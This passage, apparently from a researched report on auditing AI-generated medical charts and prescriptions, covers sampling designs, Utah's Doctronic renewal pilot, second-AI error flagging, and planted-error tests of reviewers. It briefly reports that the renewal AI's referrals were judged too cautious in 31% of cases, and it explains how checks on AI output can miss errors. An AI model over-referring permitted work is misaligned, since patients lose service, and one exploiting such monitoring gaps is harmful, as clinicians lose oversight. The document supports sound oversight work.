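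The doctors may have come to rely on the highlights and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before the centres had AI. The loss of skill may have outweighed the help from the software, or the workload or mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They seem at least as likely to have become less attentive, and they might recover from that more quickly.

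The result applies only loosely to chart review, because an endoscopist searches a moving image and can't return to it after the examination, while an auditor can reread a pathology report. But both have to find something without a prompt. An auditor used to the AI's summary may have become slower at finding the relevant page of a long record, or less sure what it means. That would lower the auditor's ability to tell wrong entries from correct ones (d′), and telling the auditor to be more suspicious would not restore it.

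There appears to be no comparable before-and-after study of medical coders or chart abstractors. The closest evidence is the audit of infants' charts, where the error rate may have fallen partly because of practice. If practice improves abstraction, staff who stop abstracting charts could lose some of that improvement, but nobody has measured how much or how fast. The usual remedy is to return some of the work to people, which a later section covers.

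Registrars who join after the software arrives present a harder problem, because they have only seen records that the AI has already filled in. Experienced registrars can compare AI output with what years of manual abstraction have taught them to expect. A before-and-after study like the one in Poland would miss new registrars' lack of practice, because they have no earlier performance to compare with.

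## Choosing which records people check

A clinic that has time to check only 100 of its 2,000 weekly charts can choose which 100. In the earlier examples, it picked them at random from the whole week. If it has some idea where the errors are, it can pick charts accordingly and find several times as many errors in the same hours, but it will learn less about the charts it leaves out.

### Where to spend 100 checks

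Suppose again that 1% of charts, or 20 a week, are wrong, but that a tenth of the charts contain 60% of the errors. These 200 charts might come from visits with several people in the room or from patients with complex histories, which British doctors named as common settings for scribe errors. Twelve of the 200 (6%) are wrong, compared with eight of the other 1,800 (about 0.4%).

For a simple random sample, software numbers all the charts and draws 100 of the numbers. The sample contains one error on average.

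For a stratified sample, staff divide the charts into groups and draw a set number at random from each. This helps when a group is so small that a simple random sample would include few of its charts. In the earlier example of patients who speak through an interpreter, the software got one in five of their charts wrong, but a random sample of 100 charts included only about five of theirs. If the clinic draws 20 charts a week from that group, even reviewers who catch only 40% of errors (s = 0.4) have an 81% chance of catching at least one that week.

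Risk-based selection checks more records from groups where errors are more likely or more harmful. If the clinic draws all 100 charts in its sample from the risky tenth, the sample contains six errors on average.

In confidence-based selection, as in the exception review described earlier, staff open the charts that the software scores lowest. This can pick out a single doubtful chart that rules about patient types would miss, such as one where the recording cut out. It works only if charts with low scores are more likely to contain errors. To test that, staff can check a few random charts in each band of scores. If the scores are accurate, about ten of every 1,000 charts scored at 99% confidence should be wrong.

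The table compares several ways of dividing the 100 checks, assuming reviewers catch every error. The last column gives the standard error, roughly how far a week's estimate of the overall error rate typically falls from the true 1%.

| Charts checked | Errors in the sample | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1.0 | 1.0 points |
| 100 from the risky tenth | 6.0 | No estimate possible |
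| 80 from the risky tenth, 20 from the rest | 4.9 | 1.4 points |
| 28 from the risky tenth, 72 from the rest | 2.0 | 0.8 points |

The 80/20 split catches about one fewer error a week than checking only risky charts, but it also samples 20 of the other 1,800. Those 20 charts will contain an error only about once in 11 weeks, so checking them usually corrects almost nothing. They are included to help reviewers detect a change in the error rate. If an update made 10% of the ordinary charts wrong, reviewers with s = 0.4 would have a 56% chance of catching at least one error among the 20 in the first week. A clinic that checked only the risky tenth would catch none of these errors, and 180 wrong charts a week would enter the records.

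A clinic that uses the 80/20 split has to weight its results. It would find errors in 4.9% of the charts it checked, nearly five times the true rate. To estimate the overall rate, it multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of all charts:

0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.44% = 1%

Even after weighting, the 80/20 split measures the overall error rate less precisely than a simple random sample, because only 20 charts represent nine tenths of the week's charts. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of all charts and p is its error prevalence. Here that means checking 28 risky charts and 72 others, but this finds fewer than half as many errors as the 80/20 split.

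### Why part of the sample must stay random

If auditors open only the charts listed as risky, every error they find is in a listed chart, and the manager may conclude that the list is accurate. The auditors never see errors in the other charts, so the list stays the same when the software changes.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. The pathology model described earlier missed 3.1% of the metastatic cases among the reports it kept because their scores were high enough. Some errors don't lower the score at all. A program that links a pathology report to the wrong patient may still read every word of the report correctly. If it leaves an allergy out of a note, there may be no entry to score.

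The random part can be small if the clinic adds up the results over time. At 20 charts a week, staff check 260 ordinary charts in three months. If they find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate in those charts, by the rule of three, is about 1.2% for perfect reviewers and 2.9% for reviewers with s = 0.4. Each update restarts the count, so a clinic with frequent updates needs a larger random part.

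### Schedules that change with results

The amount of checking can also depend on what reviewers find. A clinic might review every chart when it first installs the software, move to a sample after a long run without errors, and return to full review after an error or an update. Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, published a similar schedule for factories in 1943. Inspectors check every item until i items in a row have passed, then check a random fraction f. When they find a defect, they return to checking every item until i in a row have passed again.

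Suppose the clinic sets i at 250 and f at 5%. Write r for the chance that a reviewer catches an error in any one chart, which is error prevalence multiplied by reviewer sensitivity. A period of full review lasts on average

u = (1 − (1 − r)^i) / (r(1 − r)^i) charts,

and a period of sampling lasts on average v = 1/(fr) charts. Over the long run, staff check (u + fv)/(u + v) of all charts.

| Charts that are wrong | Share checked, perfect reviewers | Share checked, s = 0.4 |
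|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 39% | 13% |
| 5% | Over 99% | 89% |

When 1% of charts are wrong, perfect reviewers need about 1,130 charts to finish a period of full review. Reviewers who catch only 40% of errors (s = 0.4) need about 430, because they overlook errors that should have restarted the count. They then stay on the 5% sample for 5,000 charts on average, compared with 2,000 for perfect reviewers. As a result, they correct about 5% of all errors, while perfect reviewers correct 39%. A run with no errors found is therefore weak evidence that the charts are accurate unless the clinic also knows how well its reviewers catch errors, which it could measure by planting errors.

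The schedule also needs spare staff. At three minutes a chart, a 5% sample takes the clinic five hours a week and full review takes 100. If 1% of charts were wrong, reviewers who caught every error would have to return to full review after about a week of sampling. A clinic could return to full review only after serious errors, but it would still need a plan for staffing the other 95 hours. If nobody is available, it can hold charts until someone has read them or go back to the previous version of the software.

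### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying this kind of schedule for prescriptions. The company Doctronic offers residents AI renewals of about 190 medicines for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

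The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every AI renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

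Published accounts differ on the first threshold. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as 250 patients, as the agreement does. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes this as Doctronic's own requirement. Most likely, 250 patients is the contract's minimum and the company chose a stricter count. The state could also have amended the agreement in writing, but no amendment appears to be public.

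The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine groups, such as heart drugs, contraceptives and drugs for mental health. At 250 renewals per group, doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals before they were issued. If doctors reviewed only 250 patients in total, spread over about 190 medicines, they would see little more than one patient per medicine on average and might never see the AI renew some of the less common drugs.

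Reports of the later phases vary too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires review of every decision in that phase. Oskowitz gave Nolan 10% as the size of the final sample, which is the top of the agreement's range.

Reaching 250 doesn't automatically end the first phase. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) requires consistent safety in each phase before the pilot moves to the next. The letter answered 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. They were still doing so in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*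 (2026), although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

### What the pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed these cases, and in total at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

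That method can only increase agreement, because no second doctor looked at the 91% that the first had approved. If second doctors had also read those and objected to some, both doctors would have approved fewer than 91%. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that some disagreements reflect differences between doctors, but it doesn't show which decisions were right.

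The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers judged 31% of those referrals too cautious. The state considers caution appropriate in a new system. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more. After such a change, the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the AI's decisions. The agreement does not require a return to full review after an update or a serious error, though the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

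Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its AI matched clinicians 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, that figure comes from a company study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether a long-term prescription is still suitable.

Later figures show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that local journalists obtained. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they make up at least 2.2% of its completed renewals. The low completion rate is hard to reconcile with the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal earlier in the year. Many requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the patient gave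 up.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also summarised Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. But a doctor had to approve every renewal at that stage, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

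The reviewing doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient's kidneys have been failing since the last prescription and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the reviewing doctor could make the same mistake and be counted as agreeing. To catch the mistake, an independent reviewer would need the patient's medical records. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. The American College of Physicians opposes moving to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

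At the pilot's current size, doctors would check very few renewals in the last phase. The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 67 a month, so doctors would read between three and seven a month. Suppose 2% of renewals are wrong and doctors catch 90% of the errors they see. With seven checks, they would have a 12% chance of catching at least one error that month. The founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year. At 2,000 renewals a month, checking the same 5% to 10% would mean 100 to 200 checks. While the service is small, a minimum number of checks for each group of medicines would protect patients better.

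### Stricter checks for riskier drugs

The state has also considered risk-based review. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the request to a doctor. They would also see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would have their first visit at 60 days.

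Under these rules, doctors spend their time on drugs where a mistake could be dangerous, even if the AI rarely makes one. The rules don't depend on the AI correctly estimating its own uncertainty, though the bleeding questions depend on patients answering accurately.

A list of risky drugs can still be wrong. The memorandum says the approved list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but Nonalgorithmic points out that it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use. The memorandum also proposes blood tests for patients who take chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. If checks were based only on risk, drugs that the state had wrongly classed as safe would get the least attention. Doctors would therefore still need to check a random sample of renewals for drugs classed as safe.

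Reviewing a renewal is harder than most chart audits because the doctor has to judge whether a treatment is still appropriate. But a review of AI-written notes can miss small groups of patients in the same way. A clinic could review its first 250 notes and see none from children's visits.

### Programs that have coded records for years

Two American programmes have used confidence-based selection for much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short written accounts of workplace injuries in an annual survey and assigns codes for the worker's occupation, the event and the injury. Staff assigned all the codes until the 2014 survey, when software assigned about 5%. By 2019, software assigned more than 85%. The software assigns a code when its confidence passes a threshold, and staff code the rest. Alexander Measure, who worked on the system at the bureau, estimated in 2018 that its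 newer neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

Cancer registries have automated much less, only about a quarter of pathology reports in 2024. The 97% accuracy threshold described earlier is demanding because it applies to all fields together. If a report has five fields and the program gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only about 95% of the time. A registry also needs correct facts about each patient, whereas scattered mistakes in injury records matter less because they roughly cancel out in the totals.

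The registry program's reported accuracy of over 98% can't be compared directly with the accuracy of human coders across all reports, because the program codes only the reports it rates as easy and sends the difficult ones to staff. A fair comparison would have people code a random sample of those easy reports without seeing the program's answers.

Both programmes show that software can safely take over part of a coding job when people handle the uncertain cases. They are weaker evidence about errors made with high confidence, because the registries don't sample the reports where their software's confidence is highest.

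### A second AI that looks for errors

A clinic can have a second AI read every chart and pass the suspicious ones to staff, instead of relying on the software's own confidence scores. Under Utah's agreement, for example, a language model reviews every patient's conversation with the chatbot. The second AI can read far more than any team could, but it produces many false alarms when errors are rare.

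If the second AI flags 80% of wrong charts and 5% of correct ones, then of the clinic's 2,000 weekly charts it flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 99 of the 1,980 correct ones. Only 14% of the 115 flagged charts contain errors, but 115 randomly chosen charts would contain about one wrong chart instead of 16. The higher share of wrong charts may also help reviewers, who tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

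The advantage shrinks as the first system improves. If only two charts a week are wrong, the second AI still flags about 100 correct ones, and fewer than 2% of its flags identify real errors. A reviewer who has rejected 60 flags in a row may reject the next one without opening the source.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to reduce false alarms by dividing error detection into steps. They used 1,000 radiology reports that doctors had not marked as erroneous. In the simplest design, one model searched each full report and checked the possible errors it found, all in a single step. In the most complex design, a small model first extracted the findings and conclusions, then a larger model listed possible errors and re-examined each one separately.

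| Result per 1,000 reports | Single step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged for people to read | 192 | 88 |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 6.3% | 15.9% |
| Real errors found | 12 | 14 |
| Cost of running the models | $9.72 | $5.57 |

The extra steps more than halved the reading without losing real errors. A random sample of 88 reports would have contained only about one of the 14. Most of the remaining false alarms concerned statements with the same clinical meaning in different words, or discrepancies that the report didn't support. The larger model was OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

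These results cover only the reports that the AI flagged, so they don't show how many errors it missed. The models also compared parts of a report with each other without using the scans. If the radiologist had overlooked a tumour, the report would still be consistent, so this comparison wouldn't reveal the error. Chart audits have the same limit if the second AI reads a finished note without the recording or the rest of the chart.

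Even with access to the source, a second AI can make the same mistake as the first. Suppose a patient says "fifteen" on a poor recording and both systems interpret it as "fifty". If the systems share eight of the clinic's 20 weekly errors and the second AI catches 80% of the other 12, it catches about 10 of the 20. A vendor that tested it only on errors the two systems don't share would still report 80%. Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but a bad recording or an out-of-date document can cause errors in both.

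Flags can also change how people check unflagged records. Volunteers in Kunar and colleagues' experiments missed a large proportion of rare cancers when a computer prompt marked the wrong place. A doctor who gets used to flags may similarly sign an unflagged note after only a glance, as if the second AI had approved it. If doctors caught a quarter fewer errors in unflagged notes, that could cancel part of the benefit of flagging, but no study described here has measured this effect for charts.

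Staff should therefore check some unflagged charts at random. With time for 100 charts a week, they could read 80 of the 115 flagged charts, which would contain about 11 errors, and 20 unflagged ones. If the second AI really catches 80% of errors, about 0.2% of the unflagged charts are wrong. If it catches only half, about 0.5% are. At 20 a week, staff would need nearly two years to check 2,000 unflagged charts, and even perfect reviewers would find only about four errors at the lower rate and eleven at the higher one. A clinic that wants to know sooner how many errors the second AI misses has to check more unflagged charts for a few months, or compare its results with those of other clinics that use the same two systems.

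## Testing the checkers with planted errors and second readers

Suppose the clinic's auditors check 1,000 charts over ten weeks and find four errors. The software may have made only those four, or it may have made ten and the auditors caught 40%, or it may have made 40 and they caught 10%. All three explanations produce the same audit report, and checking more charts in the same way wouldn't show which one is right. The clinic has to measure s, the share of errors its reviewers catch. It can put known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers find, or it can have a second person read the same charts independently and compare the two sets of findings.

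### How to plant errors

A planted error is a known error that someone puts into the review queue to test the reviewers. A clinic could run the test in five steps:

1. Someone who doesn't review charts collects errors that the software has really made, from earlier audits, complaints and corrections, and picks a realistic mix.
2. That person copies some correct charts into the queue, changes one fact in each copy and confirms that the source contradicts it. To plant an omission, they delete a fact, such as an allergy. The original records stay as they were.
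3. Reviewers work through the queue without knowing which charts are tests. The clinic records whether they flag each planted error and what correction they save.
4. After submitting a test chart, the reviewer learns that it was a test and sees the error beside the source.
5. Staff delete every planted copy before releasing the batch, whether or not anyone caught the error, and leave the tests out of the measured error rate.

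If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate, s, is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If the same reviewers find real errors in 1% of charts, dividing by s gives a true rate of about 1.7%. The uncertainty in s alone means the true rate could be from 1.4% to 2.2%. To know s to within five percentage points, the clinic would need about 370 planted errors.

Adding five test charts to the 100 that staff check each week would produce 50 results in ten weeks. At three minutes a chart, reviewing them would add 15 minutes a week, though preparing good errors takes longer. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If five people split the 50 tests evenly and one of them catches six out of ten errors, the interval for that person's catch rate runs from 31% to 83%.

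The answer also depends on which errors the clinic plants. Suppose half are wrong doses, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 30%. Reviewers then catch 60% of the planted errors. But if four in five of the software's real errors are omissions, reviewers catch only 42% of real errors, and a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of 2.4%. The clinic can calculate s separately for each kind of error, but it still has to know how common each kind is. It can't learn this from past audits alone, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

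### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted errors. Threat image projection systems add pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When screeners spot one, the system tells them it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images, in line with earlier figures of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

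Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images for realism. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the system had added a weapon to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% where it had added one to a bag. A screener who learns to recognise such flaws could score well without being good at finding real weapons. The ratings can't show how often this happens, because the screeners had just spent an hour learning what flaws to look for. When asked for a general impression, they said only 14% of the images looked artificial.

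Undercover tests at American airports have produced much worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. These tests cover the whole checkpoint, and the testers try to hide the weapons, so unrealistic images don't necessarily explain the gap. Still, an airport can't assume that its screeners would find 88% of real weapons. A chart auditor might likewise catch a planted error without opening the source, because the sentence doesn't sound like the AI scribe or because no doctor would prescribe the drug.

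### High accuracy without many catches

Pharmacists and technicians do a simpler kind of matching when they compare filled prescriptions with the orders. Pharmacy Times (2003) reports that checkers missed about 5% of artificial errors in simulated pharmacy orders. In *Review of Tech-Check-Tech* (2002), Wilson similarly found that technicians detected 97% of errors and pharmacists 94%. However, only two of the ten studies Wilson reviewed reported a detection rate.

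Other pharmacy studies report accuracy, which can be high even if checkers catch nothing. *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program* (Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet, 1995) describes a Canadian hospital where technicians had to check medicines for six wards, with three or four errors planted in each ward's supply. They passed if they were at least 99.8% accurate over all the medication strips, rather than over the planted errors alone. If 10,000 strips contained 20 errors, a technician who approved everything would reach 99.8%.

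*Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) reports accuracy of 99.89% for trained technicians and 99.52% for pharmacists, but neither figure gives the share of errors they caught. A clinic that judges its auditors of AI-processed charts by accuracy could likewise overestimate how many errors they catch. If 1% of charts are wrong, an auditor who approves every chart unread is right 99% of the time but catches no errors.

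### Simulated errors in radiotherapy charts

Radiotherapy offers a closer comparison with chart review. Before a patient's first treatment, a physicist checks the plan against the prescription, the scans and other records. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tested this review with six mock charts containing 17 errors. The researchers took the errors from a hospital's incident reports and an international database, choosing those that scored highest for frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would and caught the errors 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%), though the detection rate varied widely between errors.

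| Planted error | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beams aimed at the wrong point in a reference image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong aiming point in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Plan based on the wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The physicists did well at comparing two doses, much as an auditor compares a dose in a note with the transcript. They never noticed the wrong CT scan, perhaps because everything else in the plan could still look consistent. A chart that contains another patient's pathology report could mislead an auditor in the same way. A clinic that planted only wrong doses would overestimate how many misfiled reports its auditors catch.

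The reviewers in that study worked on mock charts. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped faulty plans into the real weekly meetings where doctors review one another's work. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that the time spent on a plan and its place in the meeting may have affected detection. Talcott and colleagues suggest holding shorter meetings and routinely planting faulty plans. The detection rate may be lower than in the mock-chart study because the doctors were working under ordinary conditions, but the reviewers and errors also differed.

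In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would catch errors in radiotherapy plans produced by AI. The software planned treatment for 20 prostate patients, and the researchers deliberately entered a wrong prescription or safety margin in five cases. The margin is the extra border of tissue that receives radiation in case the target moves. Five physicists reviewed every plan. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three prescriptions were wrong.

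Three of the five physicists caught all four wrong margins, while the other two never commented on margins and missed them all. The average catch rate was therefore 60%, although no physicist's own rate was close to that. The three who caught every wrong margin also flagged many of the 16 correct ones, and one flagged 14. Someone who flags nearly everything will catch nearly every planted error, so a test also has to include correct charts and count false alarms. The physicists explained that measuring a three-dimensional margin by hand is difficult, which suggests that better measuring tools would help more than a reminder to pay attention.

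Reviewers can also notice an error and still let it through. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists checked CT scans that contained planted problems. Four responded correctly to all the problems. The fifth pointed out every problem aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans, scoring 33%. In the London case, a member of staff likewise spotted a false diagnosis but then saved the wrong version of the summary. A clinic should therefore score the record that a reviewer saves, not just whether the reviewer mentions the error.

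### Can planted errors make reviewers better?

Planted errors may improve the reviewing they measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tried this with simulated luggage X-rays. Volunteers searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra images, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback on the extra images. The volunteers' miss rate was then no higher for the rare weapons than for the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, because the bursts had made them more willing to flag an item but no better at recognising a weapon.

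According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, working screeners also found more weapons in a set of images where weapons were common, and the improvement carried over to the next set, where weapons were rare again. Chen and Howe report that bursts made both screeners and cytologists better at telling targets from other items, but that the effect fades over a few dozen images. An auditor who reads 20 charts a day might need a new burst every two or three days.

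Planted items seem to work about as well scattered through the queue as grouped in one block. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In the main task, one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or spread throughout the task. False alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting raised the share of rare targets found from 68% to 76%.

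The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the planted displays contained only Ts, they became no better at finding Os. Chen and Howe describe a similar result with luggage, where showing people a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find rare guns. If these results apply to charts, planting wrong doses will not make auditors better at noticing missing allergies.

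Becker and colleagues conclude that planting helps because targets seem more common, not because of the feedback alone. Caruso and colleagues explain the effect of bursts similarly. The clinic's test would therefore change the conditions it was meant to measure. With five planted errors and one real one among 105 charts, errors would be almost six times as common as before. The measured s would apply only while the planting continued, and reviewers at a clinic that stopped after ten weeks might start missing more errors again.

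Feedback is still useful for training. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues recommend practising on simulated errors in *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review*, because a physicist may check several plans before meeting a serious problem. New registrars who have never abstracted charts by hand would have even more to gain from this practice.

### Estimating what two readers both missed

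A second reader can measure how well people catch the software's real errors, without anyone planting new ones. The two people read the same charts without seeing each other's flags. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, all confirmed against the source, and six appear on both lists. Together they have found 16 different errors.

The overlap gives an estimate of how many they both missed. The first reader found six of the second reader's 10 errors, which suggests that the first reader catches 60% of errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20, so both readers missed four. The general formula is

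N = (a × b) / m

where N is the estimated number of errors, a and b are the numbers that each reader found, and m is the number they both found. Ecologists call the method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers as small as 12, 10 and 6, the estimate is rough, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 17 to 31 errors.

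The formula assumes that an error one reader misses is no harder than average for the other. Suppose there are 30 errors, and ten are too well hidden for either reader to catch. Of the other 20, the first reader could still find 12 and the second 10, with six found by both. The formula would again estimate 20 errors in total, with four missed by both readers, when they had both missed 14. The first reader's true sensitivity would be 40% rather than the estimated 60%.

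Some targets seem to be consistently hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026), 22 people searched each display twice. They missed a target both times in 4.8% of displays with two clearly visible targets, about the rate expected by chance, and in 17.8% of displays where one of the two targets was faint. In the displays with a faint target, people mostly missed the same target again. The study compared people with themselves, but a target that is hard to see will usually be hard for other people too. In the Japanese transplant registry, for example, different operators probably misread some of the same fields.

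Other problems can make the estimate too high. If one reader concentrates on drugs and the other on dates, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they catch nearly everything. Unchecked false alarms also raise the estimate, because they usually appear on only one reader's list. If two of each reader's findings were false alarms, the readers would have found 10 and 8 real errors, with 6 in common, and the estimate would fall from 20 errors to about 13.

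Second reading also takes a lot of time when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, two people would have to read about 2,000 charts to come across 20 errors. At three minutes a chart, this would take the second reader 100 hours, compared with two and a half hours for someone to review 50 planted errors. Unlike catching planted errors, though, the extra reading corrects real mistakes.

Experiments disagree about how much a second reader adds. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 research, in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets. Chen and Howe directly compared second readings with planted targets. In one condition, two people read each image and a third settled any disagreement. In the other, one person read each image, and the researchers used the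 time saved to add many images with planted targets. Neither method was clearly better at separating targets from other items, but only 14 people did the initial readings, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Adding a different kind of check may catch more errors than repeating the same one. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study of radiotherapy errors in which the physicist's review alone caught 63%. Together, the physicist's review, checks by doctors and therapists, and a measurement of the radiation caught 97%. For charts, a second person who starts from the medication list or the pathology report may catch errors that a second reading of the note would miss.

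The clinic can use planted errors to test how far two readers' misses overlap. If one reader catches 30 of 50 planted errors and the other catches 25, both should catch about 15 of the same errors if their misses are unrelated. If they have 20 in common, the formula gives a total of about 38 instead of 50. The formula's estimates for real errors are then probably too low as well, perhaps by more, since the hardest real errors may be ones nobody thought to plant.

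### Keeping the test safe and fair

A planted false allergy could harm a patient if it reached a pharmacy. This risk is easier to control in a sample audit than in full review, because the audited record is already on file and the auditor can work on a copy that never goes back into the chart. In full review, the draft that the doctor signs becomes the record, so a planted error that the doctor misses could enter it. To prevent this, the clinic would need software that stops staff from releasing a test note, and it would have to tell the doctor about the test before the doctor acted on the note.

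If an error is planted in a copy of a record, an auditor who opens the live chart will see that the two don't match. Using fictional patients avoids this. In *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, researchers studied 57 hospital pharmacies using test patients whose prescriptions contained errors. But a fictional patient needs a believable history, or staff will recognise the test. Any clinic that uses planted errors for long should also keep changing them, because reviewers may learn to look for the earlier ones.

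Staff may see secret tests as a trap, especially if they could lose their job over a low score. A clinic can tell them in advance that the queue contains planted errors without saying where. Chen and Howe told their participants this because they thought a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. The consultant Leigh Coney, quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests planting errors in AI output and sharing the results with the whole team anonymously. But if two reviewers never check a certain field, anonymous totals would not identify them. Giving reviewers their own results in private would help those two without turning ten uncertain test results into a performance rating.

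These objections are reasons to design the test carefully, but they don't outweigh the value of knowing s. Even a crude test can reveal that nobody checks a particular field. The exact percentage is less trustworthy, because planted errors may be easier or harder for reviewers to spot than the software's own.

No clinic appears to have published results from planting errors in its routine audits of AI-written charts. Court and colleagues tested AI-generated treatment plans, but the errors were in what people had entered, not in the AI's output. The experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients is closer to such an audit, but it used only four errors, fewer than a clinic planting five new ones a week would use in its first week.

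## Arranging the work so that people keep checking

If a clinic's auditors catch only 40% of planted errors, the clinic can give them more charts or change how they read each one. With more charts, auditors would catch more errors in total but still miss most of the errors in the charts they read. Changing the work might raise the catch rate, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly in flight simulators and in experiments where people made decisions with AI advice. Some of these changes take time that auditors could have spent on more charts, so they have to raise the catch rate enough to make up for the charts left unread.

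### Returning some charts to hand processing

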